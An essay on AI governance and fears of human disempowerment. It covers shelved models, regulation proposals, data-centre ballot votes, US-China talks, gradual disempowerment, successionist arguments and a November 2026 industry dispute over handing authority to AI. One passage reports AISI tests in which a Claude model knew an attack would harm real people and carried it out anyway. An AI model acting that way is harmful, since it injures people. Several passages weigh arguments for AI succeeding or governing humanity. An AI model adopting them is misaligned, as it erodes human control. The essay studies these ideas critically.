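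Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI gave up a product in the middle of an expensive race, so safety tests can clearly affect what a company sells. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap was short. The decision was also voluntary, and a company under more pressure might have lowered its standards instead.

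Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants laws that would bind every leading developer. In September he called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Five such waits would add 10 to 15 months, which could be valuable if AI is speeding up AI research as much as METR's findings suggest.

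The plan is not law, and it has critics on both sides. According to an Axios report in December, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit. A large company can afford inspections more easily than a small one, but the waiting period would mostly hold back whichever company was ahead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill, introduced in September but not enacted, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Amodei opposes a general pause.

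Voters have had more immediate success against the data centres that AI needs. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and the votes showed that people can stop a project without understanding or caring how the AI works. But a company that loses in one county can build in another, so the effect on AI as a whole will be small unless such restrictions become common enough to make computing power scarce or expensive.

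China is the hardest problem for all these efforts. Its best models are only months behind the American ones, so repeated delays in the United States alone could soon erase the American lead. Dafoe's mechanism implies that an agreement between the two countries would do more than anything else to make restraint last.

Axios reported in September that the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written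 statement from the talks included this.

Neither government has announced a limit on the AI systems its companies may train, or a way for the other government to check compliance. Agreement on nuclear limits was also slow. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after the first explosion and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

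## What the claim would mean for society

A government might want to limit AI because nobody is steering it, because it no longer needs people, or because it has aims of its own. These are different problems, and some would leave people with much less power than others:

| If technology is | Who is responsible for harm | What governments can still do | What happens to human work |
|---|---|---|---|
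| Uncontrolled | The people and companies that make, sell and use each product | Tax, regulate or ban particular uses | Jobs change in ways nobody planned, but the economy still needs people |
| Self-sufficient | Whoever built or released the system | Contain or destroy it, but not starve it of workers | Production can carry on without it |
| Self-directed | The makers and owners, and perhaps the system itself | Bargain with the system or deter it, as well as trying to contain it | It depends partly on what the machines want |

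Road traffic is uncontrolled in the sense that nobody decided how many cars the world should have. But a court can work out who caused a crash, and governments have made driving much safer. About 8,000 people died on Britain's roads in 1966 and about 1,600 in 2023, despite far more traffic. It is harder to blame anyone when many small acts together cause harm, as with exhaust fumes, so governments tax fuel or set emissions limits for manufacturers instead.

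No technology is self-sufficient yet, but introduced species give some idea of how hard one might be to control. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler, released about two dozen rabbits in Australia to hunt. They spread across most of the continent without his further help, but he was still responsible for releasing them. Australian governments have since fought rabbits with fences, poison and viruses. Taxes and strikes can change an industry, but they don't affect rabbits and might not affect a self-sufficient technology either.

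The law already has a rough model for self-directed technology. In many countries, employers are liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even though employees have aims of their own. Courts could treat a company that runs AI agents the same way. Punishing the agent instead would do little for its victims unless it had money to compensate them, and it would give the company an excuse.

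Calling technology natural can provide a similar excuse, which was Carrico's political objection to Smart's laws. If a company replaces half its staff with AI and describes this as evolution, it makes its managers' decision sound like something nobody chose. The managers and shareholders gain from that description because people are less likely to demand compensation when nobody seems responsible.

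### Do better learners become kinder?

Smart is the most hopeful of the writers who expect technology to outgrow people. He thinks people can delay harmful technologies and speed up good ones. He argues in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams that human and technological networks become more ethical as they become more complex, and he expects machine life to be more empathic and self-restrained than biological life could be.

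His main evidence is historical. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker and the historian Rutger Bregman, who argue that people have become better at restraining themselves. He also compares the process to growing up, since adults are more predictable than children. But he admits there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

Smart's comparison with growing up doesn't help him much, because a predictable person, such as a long-serving prison guard, can still be cruel. One reader of the essay also objected that critics dispute Pinker's history, and that western civilisation took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart replied that the fall hurt a particular set of organisations more than it hurt the wider network. If he is right, a network can make progress while people in one part of it do very badly.

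Greater learning ability helps with the part of ethics that depends on knowing what hurts people. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug harms unborn babies can't protect them from it. But someone can know what hurts people without caring about it. A con artist also has to learn what people hope for and fear, and learning this better will make him better at deceiving them.

In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out. Newer Claude models behaved much better, so agents don't have to behave worse as they become more capable, though greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee better behavior.

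A stronger argument for Smart's view is that honesty is often in one's own interest. A shopkeeper who cheats regular customers will lose them, so a shopkeeper who learns quickly should soon learn to be fair. Machines could learn the same lesson, as long as they need something from the people they deal with. A machine that no longer needed people would have less reason to be fair, like a shopkeeper who is leaving town tomorrow.

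### People as the cells of something larger

Agüera y Arcas, whose team created the soup of self-copying programs, expects people and machines to keep needing each other. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book published on the Antikythera website, he argues that AI is part of a "major evolutionary transition", like the one in which single cells formed animals.

The term "major transition" comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, things that used to reproduce separately become able to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. They also divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Agüera y Arcas thinks much of this has already happened to people in cities, since most of them, like cells taken from their bodies, couldn't survive alone.

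He illustrates the dependence with a nuclear weapon that explodes high above the United States and destroys most of the country's electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The country would have coped in 1924, when only half of American homes had electricity. Today its water, fuel and food supplies would fail, and a great many people would soon die.

This is good evidence that people depend on machines, but the comparison with cells is weaker. People and AI systems do divide up work, and a trained model is a new way to store information. But people can still have children without AI, and AI models have never reproduced independently. Most cells in a body share the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body still helps those genes survive. People and AI systems have no such shared interest, so their cooperation would have to rely on laws, contracts and training.

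Agüera y Arcas thinks much of the fear of AI comes from our habit of asking who is in charge. He points out that it is hard to say whether farmers control wheat or wheat controls the farmers who spend their lives looking after it. He says AI has no reason to steal our food or our partners, and that it depends on human culture even more than we do. But he also mentions that nobody thinks battery chickens have done well just because there are so many of them. That counts against his optimism, because it means the larger whole can flourish while some of its members have miserable lives.

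He is more worried about jobs, and retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford. In it, aliens who learn quickly, want nothing and work for free arrive on Earth. Any business that refuses to use them goes bankrupt. The owners of the other businesses get rich for a while, but their former employees can't afford to buy much, so the economy collapses. Ford's remedy is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

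If Ford is right about the collapse, business owners have a selfish reason to support a basic income, because they need customers. But an economy could keep growing without ordinary customers, by building data centres and power stations for machines.

### Institutions that stop needing people

That second possibility is part of the argument in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose control of society without any AI system disobeying anyone:

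1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and cooperation.
2. AI lets companies and governments manage with fewer people, and competition punishes the ones that hold back.
3. People then earn less and pay less tax, so they have less to offer and less to withhold.
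4. Companies and governments therefore have less reason to serve them, and the trouble in one institution spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.

A government could stop needing most of its citizens long before machines were self-sufficient enough to run mines and chip factories without people.

Rulers depend on the cooperation of police and soldiers. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An automated force would hold back only if its designers or commanders wanted it to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed the consent of many people to raise armies and collect taxes, but may soon be able to get force from machines and revenue from data centres.

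The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", countries that get their money from sources like oil instead of their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments can afford to pay less attention to ordinary people because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Norway is an exception, a healthy democracy with a great deal of oil. But it was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still taxes its people heavily. Good institutions may therefore survive a windfall, but Norway doesn't show that they would survive if citizens' work became worthless.

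Pensioners are a better objection, because they show that support can outlast economic usefulness. Most do no paid work, but governments spend huge sums on them because they vote and because workers expect to grow old themselves. It is less clear that this support would last if nearly everyone were without paid work, with no working majority to back it.

A basic income would replace lost wages, but it would also make people dependent on whoever paid it, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Governments now depend on taxpayers, and a large basic income would reverse that dependence. Citizens could still vote, but a government that controlled everyone's income would have a new way to pressure them.

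Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this picture is too deterministic, because it includes plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that makes them better. People who lose power usually notice and organise. He expects serious conflict over AI, which could begin before most of what people fear has happened, because they will react to what they think is coming. The votes against data centres in November 2026 fit this prediction.

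Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but doubt it would be enough, since companies and governments could use their growing power to weaken it. Neither side can settle this from history, because people have never had to resist an economy that didn't need them. Workers can strike only while someone needs their work, so rules may be easier to win now than in twenty years.

### Labour's share of American income

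If institutions were beginning to need people less, one sign might be a fall in workers' share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that labour's share of American output had stayed close to 60 per cent for more than a century. A narrower measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, has fallen from about 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1970 to a little over half in recent years.

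The 60 per cent figure also includes part of what self-employed people earn, so the two measures can't be compared directly. The decline in employees' share is real, but it started long before today's AI models. Agüera y Arcas notes that American wages began to fall behind economic growth around 1980. Economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees, among other things.

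AI may have contributed recently to the fall in labour's share of income, but not necessarily by replacing workers. If chip companies make enormous profits from the AI boom, labour's share falls even if every worker keeps the same job at the same pay. The share can also fall while wages rise. If a country's income grows from 100 to 110 and its workers' pay grows from 52 to 55, the workers earn nearly 6 per cent more, but their share drops from 52 per cent to 50.

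Employment has also held up better than some people expected. In an October lecture at Harvard, OpenAI executive Dean Ball said that people who think machines will inevitably sideline humans would have predicted far more joblessness by now if they had known what AI could do (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). This is a fair point against their timing but weaker evidence about the long run, since companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

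### Should more capable minds take over?

Some people would welcome successors to humanity. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, describes AI in *The future of AI* as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe. He concludes that we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that AI, or people enhanced by it, will succeed us. He said that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will end up with the most resources and power. The last reason is doubtful even among people, since the most intelligent person in a country rarely runs it. A much larger gap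 in intelligence might matter more, as it does between people and chimpanzees.

Even if all four claims are true, they don't show that the outcome would be good. People who believe that something bad is inevitable still have reason to delay it, soften it or prepare for it, just as doctors try to postpone death. To justify welcoming AI successors, Sutton has to show that they would be valuable.

In The Trajectory's interview *Martin Rees*, the British cosmologist says that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, and that we should step aside if our successors are conscious. The condition matters because a universe full of clever machines that feel nothing would contain nobody to enjoy it. But the leading theories of consciousness conflict on whether even an exact simulation of a human brain would be conscious, so we might step aside for machines that aren't.

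Forethought, a research organisation, argues instead for handing decisions to AI systems, though not necessarily for replacing people. It expects these systems to make much better decisions than we do on many important subjects. It also wants them to be willing to revise their values after careful reflection, because a future fixed to today's values might miss nearly everything worthwhile. This worry is reasonable, since we would still have slavery if people in 1700 had fixed their values for ever. But people abolished slavery by arguing with one another, so the example supports continuing to debate our values more than leaving that debate to AI systems.

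It would also be hard to tell whether the machines' decisions were better. People could check the results of a medical treatment, but if an AI system reached a moral conclusion that nearly everyone found repulsive, people would need some standard of their own to decide whether it was wise or faulty.

*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against choosing "better" AI successors over our own descendants. In its thought experiment, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Most people would see this as a loss for the chimpanzees, unlike their gradual evolution into something like us.

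We can accept that machines might matter as much as people without agreeing that they should replace us. People who want machines to succeed us could call this favouritism towards our own species. But if a newcomer to a town is cleverer and kinder than everyone who lives there, that may be a good reason to find them a house, but not to give them a resident's house.

Another problem is consent. A large part of the objection to AI taking over is that nobody has asked people whether they want it to. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so many readers thought he was happy for machines to replace people. Torres (2026) responded in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that practically all of the world's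 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue about this in public. Ball told his Harvard audience that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will run companies and governments, and that people in the industry accept this because it seems inevitable, not because they think it's good. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company similarly says he would prefer an outcome other than rule by a benevolent AI, but sees no alternative once superintelligence arrives and thinks nobody can now stop it.

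This sense of inevitability is convenient for the companies, because an engineer who thinks someone will build the machine anyway can help build it with a clearer conscience. The engineer may be sincere, but this convenience gives the rest of us good reason to ask for evidence that the machine is inevitable.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions who said that some employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. It also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what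 they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

Leaders of rival companies had already taken the opposite position, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his full statement, published in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions than democracy. He says he would not give up self-determination for efficiency even if they were right, and he thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

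He distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Automating tasks can save lives, but he thinks society may need to slow it down where it threatens many jobs, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors. He adds that people may want to keep doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

The distinction is sensible, and it answers an argument Mills attributes to supporters of handing control to AI. They say that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should mostly stop driving. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths per mile is better, but there is no such agreed measure for a tax system or a war, so a good record on tasks doesn't show that AI should govern.

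However, enough small tasks can add up to governing. Suppose a city council asks an AI system to draft its budget, and the councillors change a few lines. After ten years, the drafts are so good that nobody changes anything, and the staff who could have written one have left. The council still votes on the budget and has legal authority over it, but it has lost most of its ability to choose. Kulveit and colleagues fear this outcome, and Amodei doesn't explain in his reply how to prevent it.

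Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic, and his complaint has some force. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz also thinks that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that the only real alternative he knows of is not to build it. Five days after Amodei's statement, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went a little further than slogans in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

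Amodei's own limit has a similar difficulty. He says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one new model after another without meaningful human supervision, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he didn't say where to draw the line. Anthropic had recently told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version directly speeds up work on the next.
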